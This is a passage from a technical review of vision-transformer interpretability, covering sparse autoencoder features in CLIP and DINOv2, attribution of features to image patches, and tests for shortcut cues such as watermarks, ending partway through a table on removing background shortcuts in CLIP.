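Removing the position encoding doesn't guarantee tokens free of position, because the model may infer position from image content. It also makes the shuffle test uninformative, since without an encoding every token moves with its patch. A feature for "top of the image" would follow the sky around the grid and look like a sky feature. Models with an encoding could also infer position from content.

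Comparing different scenes can help label the feature. If it is active on sky outdoors, ceilings indoors and leaves in photographs of a forest canopy, "usually at the top" is a better label than "sky".

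## What sparse dictionaries find in different tokens

A sparse autoencoder can only find features that occur in its training tokens, and it finds common features more easily than rare ones. A dictionary trained on class tokens can therefore differ greatly from one trained on patch tokens, even if both come from the same layer of the same model. The spatial maps from patch-token dictionaries can also be misleading, because a feature can be most active on a patch unrelated to what it represents.

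### The loss and the training tokens

An SAE reconstructs a token x as x̂ = b + Σₖ fₖdₖ. It computes the feature strengths f from the token itself:

f = ReLU(W(x − b))

W is a learned matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of this loss over all training tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features. Top-k SAEs replace the second term with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

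Because the loss is an average over tokens, the mix of tokens affects which features an SAE learns. Suppose a feature appears only in the class token, and only in one photograph out of 1,000. If the SAE is trained on class tokens, the feature appears in one vector out of 1,000. If it is trained on all 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16, the feature appears in one out of 197,000, so a dictionary entry for it would reduce the average loss very little.

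The number of active features also depends on the length of the token vectors. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the squared error but only double the penalty, so the same λ would leave more features active. A higher count in one kind of token may therefore reflect longer vectors rather than richer content.

### Class-token and patch-token dictionaries in CLIP

Some researchers train SAEs on CLIP's pooled embedding. In a CLIP ViT, this is the final class token, not an average of patches, mapped linearly into the space that images share with captions. Because the space is shared, researchers can name a feature after the word whose text embedding is closest to it. *Beyond Semantics* mentions using such dictionaries to steer image generators and to build classifiers from named concepts. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trains a separate class-token dictionary for each of three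 datasets and adjusts its features in CLIP-Large's last layer, which improved classification on all three.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE called PatchSAE on the class token and all 196 patch tokens together. They trained another on class tokens alone, with the same layer (the 11th of 12 in CLIP-Base), λ and dictionary size (49,152). The last column shows CLIP's own training loss before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

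| Training tokens | Active features per token | Squared error | CLIP's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 25 | 0.0009 | 1.986 → 1.904 |
| Class token and patches | 149 | 0.0025 | 1.962 → 1.885 |

With patches included, the SAE uses six times as many features per token and still has almost three times the error. Patch tokens probably vary in more ways than class tokens, which late in the network mostly summarise the subject of the picture. Differences in length may explain part of the gap.

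CLIP's loss falls slightly in both rows. In *Prisma*, an open-source interpretability toolkit, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) also found a lower loss with top-k SAEs on CLIP's class token, especially in later layers. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. These results call for caution, because when Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25 to 64.82 percent even though the loss improved.

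PatchSAE measures how strongly each feature activates at each patch, which yields maps for features such as a dog's nose, a hen or the printed word "milk". To test whether CLIP uses the features, Lim and colleagues found those most often active in images of each class and switched them off. Accuracy dropped sharply, while switching off an equal number of random features had little effect unless the number was large. However, they switched the features off in the class token as well as the patches, and only one layer remained after this edit. The class token may already have held most of the class information, so the test doesn't show that the patch features in the maps affect the output.

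The same ambiguity affects steering. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature at a time to a very high value on all of an image's tokens and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their score is the sum of the squared changes, so it is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. In the last of CLIP-B/32's 12 layers, 1,322 of 12,000 features scored above 0.1. If the SAE reads that layer's output, editing the patch tokens can't have affected these scores, because no later attention layer carries the edits to the class token.

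The steering study also counted the active features in each token. Patch tokens had 300 to 700, compared with 20 to 50 for tokens in the language model GPT-2, and patches near the centre of the image had the most. The class token had few in the early layers and many more from around layer 6 or 7, as one would expect of a token that starts out the same for every image.

*Prisma* trained separate SAEs on CLIP's class tokens and patch tokens. The share of dictionary features that were ever active rose with depth for class tokens and fell for patch tokens. *Prisma* concludes that information moves from the patches to the class token. But attention copies information without deleting it from its source, so this movement alone doesn't explain the decline in patch tokens. One possible additional cause is that CLIP's loss doesn't act on the final patch tokens.

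### One dictionary for all of DINOv2's tokens

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a single dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2-Base with four registers, allowing about eight active features per token. Each image yields 261 tokens: 256 for patches of 14 by 14 pixels, one class token and four registers. They required each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real tokens, which makes repeated training runs agree better. The reconstruction explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

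To see which tokens a feature belongs to, they averaged its strength at each of the 261 positions over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the result, much as Venkataramanan and colleagues did for clusters. A feature confined to the class token has an entropy of 0 bits, one spread evenly over only the four registers has 2, and one spread evenly over all tokens has about 8.

Most features had high entropy. The exceptions included features tied to a position, such as the left or bottom edge. Hundreds of features were active only on registers, but just one was active only on the class token. That feature was active in every image and seems to identify the class token.

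The register features represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style, rather than objects or their parts. This agrees with Drexlin and colleagues' finding that registers help predict an image's average colour.

The class token may still hold many features, because the count covers only those that no other token uses, and the class token can share any number with the patches. It also supplies just 0.4 percent of the training vectors, which makes rare features of its own hard to find. But the registers supply only 1.5 percent, and this fourfold difference is too small to explain why they have hundreds of exclusive features and the class token has one. Registers do seem to hold a kind of content that is mostly absent from DINOv2's other tokens.

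### Features stored away from their source

Naming a feature after the patches where it is most active works only if each patch's token describes that patch. Fel and colleagues found features for which this method fails systematically.

Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's tokens and ranked the features by their contribution to each class. If w is the classifier's weight vector for a class and dₖ is feature k's dictionary direction, the feature contributes its average strength times dₖ · w. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

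A map of such a feature suggests that the classifier relies on the background. To find out what the feature depends on, they used a method called RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the feature's strength each time. The importance of patch i is the average strength over all the masks m that leave it visible:

Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

Here f(x ⊙ m) is the feature's strength on the masked image. With 8,000 masks per explanation, the animal was the most important region, and the feature disappeared when the animal was removed. So the feature is stored in the background but derived from the animal. Since this model has registers, the effect doesn't require high-norm patches. It fits Shi and colleagues' observation that the patch most similar to the class token usually lies in the background, with or without registers.

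Fel and colleagues interpret the feature as a kind of logical statement, "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler explanation may be that the SAE allows only about eight features per token. On the rabbit, features for ears, fur and outline may fill that limit. A general "there is a rabbit in this image" feature would then survive only on background tokens, where there is less else to represent. One could check this by measuring how strongly the tokens on the rabbit point along the feature's direction before the SAE discards the weaker features.

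CLIP has similar features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes one that it labels "Despair". In one photograph, the feature is most active on a patch of bare floor, although the evidence for it in the image is a heap of spilled pills. Someone who labelled the feature from its top patches might call it "floor", or give up on interpreting it because the top patches from different images have nothing in common.

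### Tracing a feature back to the pixels

Han and colleagues propose a method called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which replaces the question of where a feature is active with the question of which patches made it active:

1. Choose an image and the token where the feature is strongest, and take the feature's strength there as the number to explain.
2. Divide this number among the token's coordinates according to how much each contributed through the SAE's encoder.
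3. Continue backwards through the transformer, layer by layer. At each step, a set of rules called AttnLRP divides the relevance of each value among the values that produced it, including those that arrived through attention.
4. Add up the relevance that reaches each input patch. The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field.

They tested the maps on CLIP-Large much as Jeanneret and colleagues tested theirs, by inserting patches into a blank image in order of relevance. If a map is right, its feature should regain its strength after a few patches. Features recovered considerably faster this way than when patches were inserted in order of the feature's own activation. The advantage held across layers but was small for features that are active on their own source. Of the four attribution methods they tried, AttnLRP worked best.

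An insertion test intervenes on the pixels, so it is better evidence than the look of a map. But an image of a few patches on a blank background is far from anything in CLIP's training data, and a feature may behave differently there. Inserting patches in order of activation is also an easy baseline to beat for features stored away from their source, because it inserts the wrong patches first.

A heat map can't show how pieces of evidence combine. Han and colleagues report that "Despair" needs both the spilled pills and a frowning face, but a map highlighting both would look the same if either alone were enough. Covering each one separately would distinguish the two cases.

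To estimate how often a feature's top patches fail to match its effective receptive field, they inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, very few features had this mismatch, and all of them were features of the class token. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22 of 24. Most late features can therefore still be interpreted from their top patches, but a researcher can't tell which ones without checking.

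The 14 percent is a rough figure. It depends on the inspectors' judgement, and it comes from a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first features have to reconstruct the token without the rest. These features tend to be broader than later ones, so the first 100 may not be representative.

### Receptive fields for every token, including the class token

The same three researchers later extended the idea. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, attach a map of input pixels to every vector in a network, so that each vector comes with the image evidence behind it. For convolutional networks, they build the maps from the bottom up. Suppose the vector v is a sum of contributions u₁, u₂ and so on from the layer below. The share of contribution i is

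μᵢ = (uᵢ · v) / ‖v‖²

If v = (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The shares always add up to 1. The map for v is the sum of the lower vectors' maps, weighted by these shares. At the input, each pixel's map is that pixel.

For transformers, Kim and colleagues use AttnLRP instead of these shares, so their procedure for SAE features on CLIP-Large is essentially CaFE. Their insertion test gives the same ranking of methods, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the test also uses the same encoder, type of SAE and amount of training data.

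The later study's main addition is its treatment of the class token. A class-token feature has no top patch, so the usual method can show which images activate it but not which parts of those images. Relevance can flow back from the class token as it does from a patch, producing maps of the image areas that contribute to the feature. For one feature, the maps covered the green areas of each scene, which suggested the label "green image". The evidence for class-token features comes from example maps like these, so it is weaker than the evidence for patch features.

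The maps can also reveal abstract features in patch tokens. One feature in layer 22 was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but its receptive fields covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature stands for "three". A few images can fit many labels, so it would help to paint out one of the three objects and see whether the feature's activation drops.

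CaFE needs only one forward and one backward pass per map, while random masking needs thousands of forward passes. But masking doesn't rely on rules for dividing relevance inside the network. It would therefore be sensible to screen many features with attribution, then check the important ones with masking.

### Features that move when the crop shifts

*Beyond Semantics* sorts features by what it calls information scope, meaning how much of the image a feature draws on. Its measure, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), needs no attribution:

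1. For each feature, take the five images that activate it most.
2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut out two crops, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. In CLIP-B/16, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels.
3. Map the feature's strength over the shared patches in both crops, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the maps, which is the smallest average distance the activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other.
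5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid, 13√2 ≈ 18.4 patches, and average over the five images.

A feature that stays on the same dog's nose scores 0. A feature that is active on a single patch and jumps four rows and three columns moves five patches and scores 5/18.4 = 0.27. For CLIP-B/16, the study classifies features scoring up to 0.14 as local and the rest as global, which gives 17,329 local features and 7,247 global ones.

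The measure came from the observation that outlier tokens often appear in a different place when the crop shifts by one patch. In CLIP-B/16, the class token's attention to outliers moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. In DINOv2-Base, the figures were 7.0 and 0.6. Outliers are few, so losing one moves a large share of the attention, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, the shared patches had identical pixels, so whether a patch becomes an outlier must depend at least partly on its position or surroundings.

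Global features activate mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their combined strength averaged 83 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other tokens, while local features averaged 10 on outliers and 32 on the others. To test what each group is useful for, the study subtracted that group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes. The table shows ImageNet accuracy from the average patch token and segmentation overlap on ADE20k, both in percent.

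| Model | ImageNet: all features | ImageNet: global removed | ImageNet: local removed | ADE20k: all features | ADE20k: global removed | ADE20k: local removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Removing global features barely affects segmentation, while removing local ones roughly halves the overlap in the first two models. DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2 show the same pattern. This difference is less informative than it looks, because local features make up nearly all of the SAE's description of an ordinary patch, so removing them leaves little for a segmentation probe to use. A fair control would remove randomly chosen features that make an equally large contribution.

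More surprisingly, classification accuracy in the larger CLIP models is still 78 to 83 percent after the tokens' local features are removed, so the rest of the vector must contain a lot of class information. That remainder includes both the global features and the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, since each figure is the best of five runs on the validation images.

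CDS measures whether a feature stays in place when the crop shifts, which is not quite the same as how much of the image it uses. An "Elsewhere" feature that always surrounds the rabbit would stay in place and count as local, although its source is outside the patches where it is active. A position feature tied to one slot of the grid would also count as local, because it moves only one patch diagonally relative to the pixels, which gives a score of √2/18.4 = 0.08, well under the threshold. So although a high CDS is good evidence that a feature doesn't describe its own patch, researchers still need attribution or masking, and a shuffle test for position, to tell whether a feature with a low score does.

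### Whether outliers store texture

The claim by Varma and colleagues that outliers are a "texture sink" has all of these problems. They trained one SAE on the highest-norm patches of DINOv2-Small and another on registers, and concluded that registers hold high-level meaning. The table shows the percentage drop in cosine similarity between the original and edited representations when they switched off five features.

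| SAE trained on | Five most active features off | Five least active features off |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| Highest-norm patches, model without registers | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Varma and colleagues infer that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features. But the least active register features have almost the same effect as the most active ones, so the 48 percent figure can't measure how important particular features are.

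There are two possible explanations, depending on how the researchers chose the least active features. Each SAE keeps exactly six features active per token. If they chose from those six, the five most active and the five least active share at least four features, so the two columns show results from nearly the same edit. If they chose from the whole dictionary, the least active features were already at zero, and switching them off changed nothing. The drop would then come entirely from replacing the registers with the SAE's reconstructions, which are poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original tokens. Varma and colleagues don't report a control in which they insert the reconstruction with all its features intact.

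The researchers ran a test without the SAE, replacing registers with averages one at a time. Replacing one register hardly changed the representations, but replacing a second lowered the similarity by about 0.50. They take this to mean that the registers work as a shared buffer with little spare capacity, and they accept that the meaning of the removed features does not drive the effect.

The result is hard to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues' experiments, where using registers from other images in the same small model did not harm classification and barely harmed segmentation. The two studies used different measures, and a few very large coordinates may have driven the fall in cosine similarity. The type of average may also matter, because one that preserves the registers' usual large activations should be fairly harmless, while one that dilutes them could push high norms back onto the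 patches. Varma and colleagues did see outlier-like signals return in the attention maps.

The texture label has a separate weakness. Gemma 3, a vision-language model, described each feature from the nine patches where it was most active. Outliers tend to sit on plain background, so this method will produce descriptions of background and texture whatever the tokens store. It would have labelled the "Despair" feature "floor". A second check, which compared the features with text in CLIP's embedding space, agreed with the labels. But it used the same tokens, which in a model this small were probably ordinary patches rather than true outliers.

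The study's results support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. Disturbing several registers in the middle of DINOv2-Small changes its representations far more than disturbing a few high-norm patches. The finding that register features have high-level meaning may also hold, and it needn't conflict with the lighting and blur features that Fel and colleagues found. They looked at features that occur only on registers, while an SAE trained on registers alone also captures features that registers share with patches. The study provides no good evidence about what true outliers contain.

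A better test would be to train an SAE on the clearly separate outliers of a model like DINOv2-Giant and trace its features back to the pixels. Good reconstruction alone would not show that the SAE had captured the outliers' content. In *Beyond Semantics*, reconstructions of DINOv2-Giant's outliers reached a cosine similarity of 0.999, but outliers from different images point in almost the same direction, so a reconstruction could score nearly as high while losing everything specific to its image.

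## Finding shortcut features by removing or planting image patches

A sparse dictionary describes what tokens contain. To find a shortcut feature, researchers also need to know which parts of the photograph the prediction depends on, so they change the photograph and record the effect on the prediction. They can remove patches to look for a cue that is already there, or plant a cue in a known position.

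### Deleting one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a removal test for ImageNet's validation images, which come with hand-drawn boxes around the labelled object. For a ViT-B/16 with 196 patch tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole image and record its confidence ŷ in the correct class, a number between 0 and 1.
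2. Delete patch token k from the input, run the model on the other 195 and record the new confidence ŷ₋ₖ.
3. Compute the token's influence, Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ. Put the token back and repeat for each of the others.

Two token spuriosity indices (TSI) then compare the influences inside and outside the box, one using averages and the other using maximums:

A-TSI = (mean Δ outside) / (mean Δ inside)

M-TSI = (largest Δ outside) / (largest Δ inside)

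A value above 1 means the tokens outside the box have more influence. Suppose an object covers ten tokens, with a mean influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.05. Outside the box, one token over a watermark has an influence of 0.10, and the other 185 have none. M-TSI is then 0.10/0.05 = 2, which flags the watermark. The mean outside the box is only 0.10/186 = 0.0005, so A-TSI is about 0.03 and the image looks unproblematic. Averaging hides a cue in a single patch, just as it does in pooled features, and Kang and colleagues recommend M-TSI.

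Both indices are ratios, so they don't show whether the influences are large enough to matter. For example, influences of 0.002 outside the box and 0.001 inside give an M-TSI of 2. In the ImageNet tests, masking the most influential token lowered confidence by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, depending on the model.

### Why deletion is cleaner than painting

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so researchers usually "remove" a region by painting it black or grey. The network can respond to the painted area as a pattern. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. In one example, the convolutional network ResNet-50 correctly classified a flatworm, but its prediction changed to "crossword puzzle" after they blacked out random patches. When they blacked out half of each image, its predictions shifted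 towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Filling the patches with other colours had much the same effect. Blurring them caused less bias, but left some of their content visible.

Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, researchers can remove image patches by deleting their tokens instead of filling the patches with a colour. They add the position vectors before deleting any tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. With this method, a ViT-Small usually kept its prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When its prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

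Comparing a ResNet that sees blacked-out patches with a ViT whose patch tokens are deleted changes both the model and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with blacked-out patches. It still had much less bias than the ResNet, so much of the ViT's advantage comes from the model. Deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

The bias can make an audit useless. LIME, a common explanation method, turns off random sets of image regions and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. When Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped barely more than random choices would. Removing those regions also changed the ResNet's predictions no faster than removing random ones. For the ViT with deleted tokens, removing regions in the order of its own LIME ranking changed predictions clearly faster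 than removing them in random order.

Deletion may help less in narrow medical tasks. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 reclassified from "tumor" to "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. They measured bias by how much the predicted class frequencies shift when random patches are missing. On one of three medical image datasets, the shift was 0.170 for the unmodified ViT and still 0.150 when attention ignored the missing patches, which has much the same effect as deleting them. However, this measure also counts some correct changes as bias, because a scan that has lost its tumour patches should look healthier.

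### Three training methods compared

Kang and colleagues applied their test to three ViT-B/16 models: one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model misclassified the other 12,458. The table shows the mean M-TSI for both groups.

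| Tokens in the box | All correct: supervised | All correct: DINO | All correct: MAE | Some wrong: supervised | Some wrong: DINO | Some wrong: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

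On the correctly classified images, DINO's most influential tokens lie on the object more clearly than those of the other two models. The models rank in the same order on A-TSI, with 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.61 for MAE. Since the architecture and the images are the same, the difference must come from training. However, in each model, the standard deviation of M-TSI on these images is larger than the mean, so a few extreme images may strongly affect the averages.

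M-TSI is highest for small objects, but it would rise for small boxes even if influence had nothing to do with location, because the largest of many values tends to exceed the largest of a few. If all 196 influences were drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the expected maximum outside a ten-token box would be about 1.8 times the expected maximum inside it, compared with 0.8 times for a 160-token box. Kang and colleagues conclude that M-TSI detects spurious cues particularly well for small objects, but they would need a baseline for each box size to separate that from the effect of size alone. Moving each box to random places in the image would give one.

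The study also concludes that misclassified images contain more spurious features. The table supports this for small objects and for DINO. For boxes of more than 80 tokens, however, the supervised and MAE models score lower on images that at least one model misclassified. Their overall A-TSI is also lower on those images.

### Watermarks, keyboards and mammograms

In several ImageNet photographs, the most influential tokens lay over a watermark instead of the labelled object, which led to high scores. So the test can locate a compact cue, but Kang and colleagues don't report how often watermarks had this effect.

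They also averaged M-TSI within each class. Among correctly classified images, the same three classes came out on top for every model:

| Class | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

Rapeseed was also in the top ten for all three. This agreement suggests a cause in the dataset, so the researchers inspected several hundred high-scoring images. A ping-pong ball can be so small that it fills a single token, so the model has to rely on the ball's surroundings. In sports photographs, the influential tokens were often on people. The box for a space bar covers one key of a keyboard, while nearly identical photographs are labeled "typewriter keyboard". For rapeseed, some boxes cover a few plants and others the whole field.

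Many of these cases are not clear shortcuts. The plants outside a small rapeseed box are still rapeseed, and a person would also use the players and the ice to recognise a puck. The indices count all such context as spurious because it lies outside the box. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the box is only a proxy. Replacing boxes with exact object outlines, which were available for 12,419 images, changed most scores by less than 0.05. Even with exact outlines, someone still has to decide which context is legitimate.

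The same difficulty affects their medical example. They fine-tuned the three models to classify breast masses in mammograms and compared the influence of tokens inside and outside the breast area. In some images, influential tokens lay outside it, for instance over fat tissue in the chest. Those predictions are worth investigating, but they show only selected cases. A radiologist would need to judge whether the region could hold relevant information, as the lymph nodes near the armpit sometimes do.

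### What single deletions can miss or disturb

Deleting one token at a time misses redundant cues. Suppose a watermark covers two tokens, and either one is enough to raise the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9. Deleting either one alone leaves the confidence at 0.9, so each is assigned an influence of zero. Deleting both would lower the confidence by 0.3. The Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over all possible sets of other tokens, would give each token 0.15. Computing it exactly for 196 tokens is impossible in practice, but deleting neighbouring tokens in blocks would catch many redundant cues.

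Shi and colleagues found that ViTs spread information about the object into background tokens, so deleting a background token at the input removes both its pixels and a place where later layers might have stored information about the object. Confidence could then fall even if the background pixels were irrelevant, and M-TSI would wrongly suggest a shortcut.

Nobody has tested this inference in these experiments. Masking patches by Patch Score doesn't settle it, because masking removes the pixels but keeps the tokens. The effect may usually be small, since ViTs often keep their predictions after losing many tokens and can perhaps store the information elsewhere. But M-TSI depends on the single largest influence outside the box, so one important storage token would be enough to distort it. A direct test would replace the patch with similar background from another photograph and keep its token.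 If confidence fell when the token was deleted but not when the patch was replaced, the token's role in storage would be the likelier cause.

Kang and colleagues compared their indices with a different test, which adds noise either to the object or to everything else. On 4,375 images from 20 classes, the two methods agreed in 60 to 80 percent of cases on whether outside cues dominated. This agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each method flags an image. If each independently flagged 20 percent of images, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

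Attention maps can't generally replace deletion either. On correctly classified images, M-TSI scores computed from attention had a correlation of 0.61 with the original scores for DINO, but only about 0.3 for the supervised and MAE models.

### Planting a cue in the training data

Detection methods are difficult to check on natural photographs because nobody has a complete list of the cues a model relies on. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, avoided this problem by creating a shortcut. They took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some dog images in the training set. They trained a new model for each of 17 shares of dog images with the square, from 0 to 100 percent. All of these models were small convolutional networks, so the experiment doesn't show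 how a ViT would learn or store the cue.

To test for the shortcut, they added the square to photographs of ships, which had never had it in training. As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the models soon began to classify these ships as dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the square held up until nearly all the training dogs had it. A model can therefore learn a shortcut well before its accuracy on ordinary test images drops.

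Bacha and George then checked whether their own method, training feature attribution, pointed to the square. It traces a prediction back to regions of the training images:

1. For a test image and a training image, compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, g_test and g_train. Each gradient describes how changing the weights would affect the error on that image.
2. Take the cosine similarity S of the two gradients. If S is negative, a training step on the training image would tend to increase the error on the test image.
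3. Compute how strongly S responds to each pixel of the training image, and map the result.

At each level, they chose five ships with the square and found the ten most harmful training images for each. They then measured what share of the most important 10 percent of pixels lay inside the square. This share rose as the square became more common, in line with the models' growing reliance on it. Part of the rise could simply be because more of the selected training images contain a square at higher levels. Repeating the measurement only on images with the square would separate the two effects.

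A second experiment shows a limit of any method that examines only the test image. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square on the sheep in the training set. The model then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such image, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because the square was missing. Deleting tokens would also miss the cue, since no token contains it. The training images that most influenced the prediction did contain the square, and the maps highlighted it.

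### Planting watermarks in test images

Researchers can also plant a cue in test images only, to test whether a model trained on natural data already responds to it. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added seven random characters at a random place in each of 998 ImageNet photographs. They ran the images with and without this watermark through 20 pretrained networks, mostly convolutional but including a ViT and BEiT, a related transformer. For each class, they computed the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 means no effect, and 1 means the watermarked image always scores higher.

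Earlier studies had linked Chinese watermarks in ImageNet's training images to the class "carton". Bykov and colleagues found that they also affect classes such as monitor, broom, apron and safe. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Watermarks in Latin or Hindi characters or in numerals had weaker effects, mainly on classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". These watermarks also cover part of the photograph, so their weaker effects suggest that the networks learned a shortcut specific to Chinese characters. A class score can change without changing the final answer, but the study cites an earlier finding that transparent Chinese watermarks reduce performance on ImageNet by 10.6 percent on average.

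These watermarks also show the problems with removal. Seven Chinese characters at the size used are roughly 210 pixels wide, so they span about 13 tokens of a ViT-B/16, and deleting any one token would leave most of the text in place. Painting over the text would be a poor test for a convolutional network, because ResNet-50 tended to predict "carton", among other classes, when patches were blacked out.

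Planted watermarks can also help test repairs, because researchers have the same photograph with and without the cue. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to evaluate methods that estimate a direction for an unwanted cue and remove it from the final image vector, much as RASA removes position from patch tokens. Ideally, a repair makes predictions on watermarked photographs as accurate as those on the clean versions, without affecting photographs that lack the cue. Across the benchmark, which also includes natural cues, a linear classifier provided directions that separated cues well, but removing those directions still harmed some predictions on images without the cue. These repairs change only the final image vector, so they can't show which patches supplied the cue.

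### From planted cues to natural ones

A method that finds a planted square can detect a compact cue in a fixed place when the model relies on it. Researchers can't infer from this test what share of natural shortcuts the method would find, because natural cues can vary in shape, overlap with the object or have no clear location.

Users may also not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted cues and tested three types of explanation: maps of important pixels, directions for named concepts and rankings of influential training images. None was effective when the user did not know about the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The pixel maps also pointed to planted cues in models that did not use them.

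*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models trained with and without the planted cue, and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations can reveal unknown cues. This comparison is useful for evaluating explanation methods, but someone auditing a model trained on natural data will rarely have a matching model known to be free of the shortcut.

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so removing individual patches won't isolate them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that common datasets for detecting AI-generated images store real photographs as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files. A detector can then learn to recognise traces of JPEG compression, which may be present in every patch. Deleting one of 196 tokens would leave the traces in the other 195. An attribution map might correctly show where the traces are strongest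 and still be "a faithful map of the wrong cause". Saving the same image in both formats and comparing the detector's answers would be a more direct test.

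## Tracing shortcuts to attention heads and features

Removing or adding a cue can show that a prediction depends on it, but not how the network carries the cue from the image patches to the prediction. If researchers can trace the cue to a few attention heads or features, they can switch those off without retraining the model.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and position

The final class token is a running sum of updates, so researchers can take it apart. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for CLIP. Leaving aside layer norm, which they handle separately, one head adds this vector to CLIP's output from token i:

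cᵢ = P · aᵢ · W hᵢ

Here hᵢ is token i's vector before the layer, aᵢ is the class token's attention weight on it, W combines the head's value and output maps, and P maps the result into the space where CLIP embeds both images and captions. Summing cᵢ over all tokens gives the head's total contribution, while summing it over heads and layers gives the contribution of one grid position.

Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs in CLIP ViT-L with their averages over many images lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. The same test on the attention layers showed that only the last four mattered much. A search then found the text descriptions that best explained how the contribution of each of the 64 heads in those four layers varied between images. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, counting, letters or places.

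The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds. Models that use the background as a shortcut often misclassify a waterbird on land. To remove this shortcut, Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the place heads by reading their descriptions and replaced the heads' contributions with averages. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The random column shows the best of five draws.

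| CLIP model | Unmodified | Ten random heads averaged | Place heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
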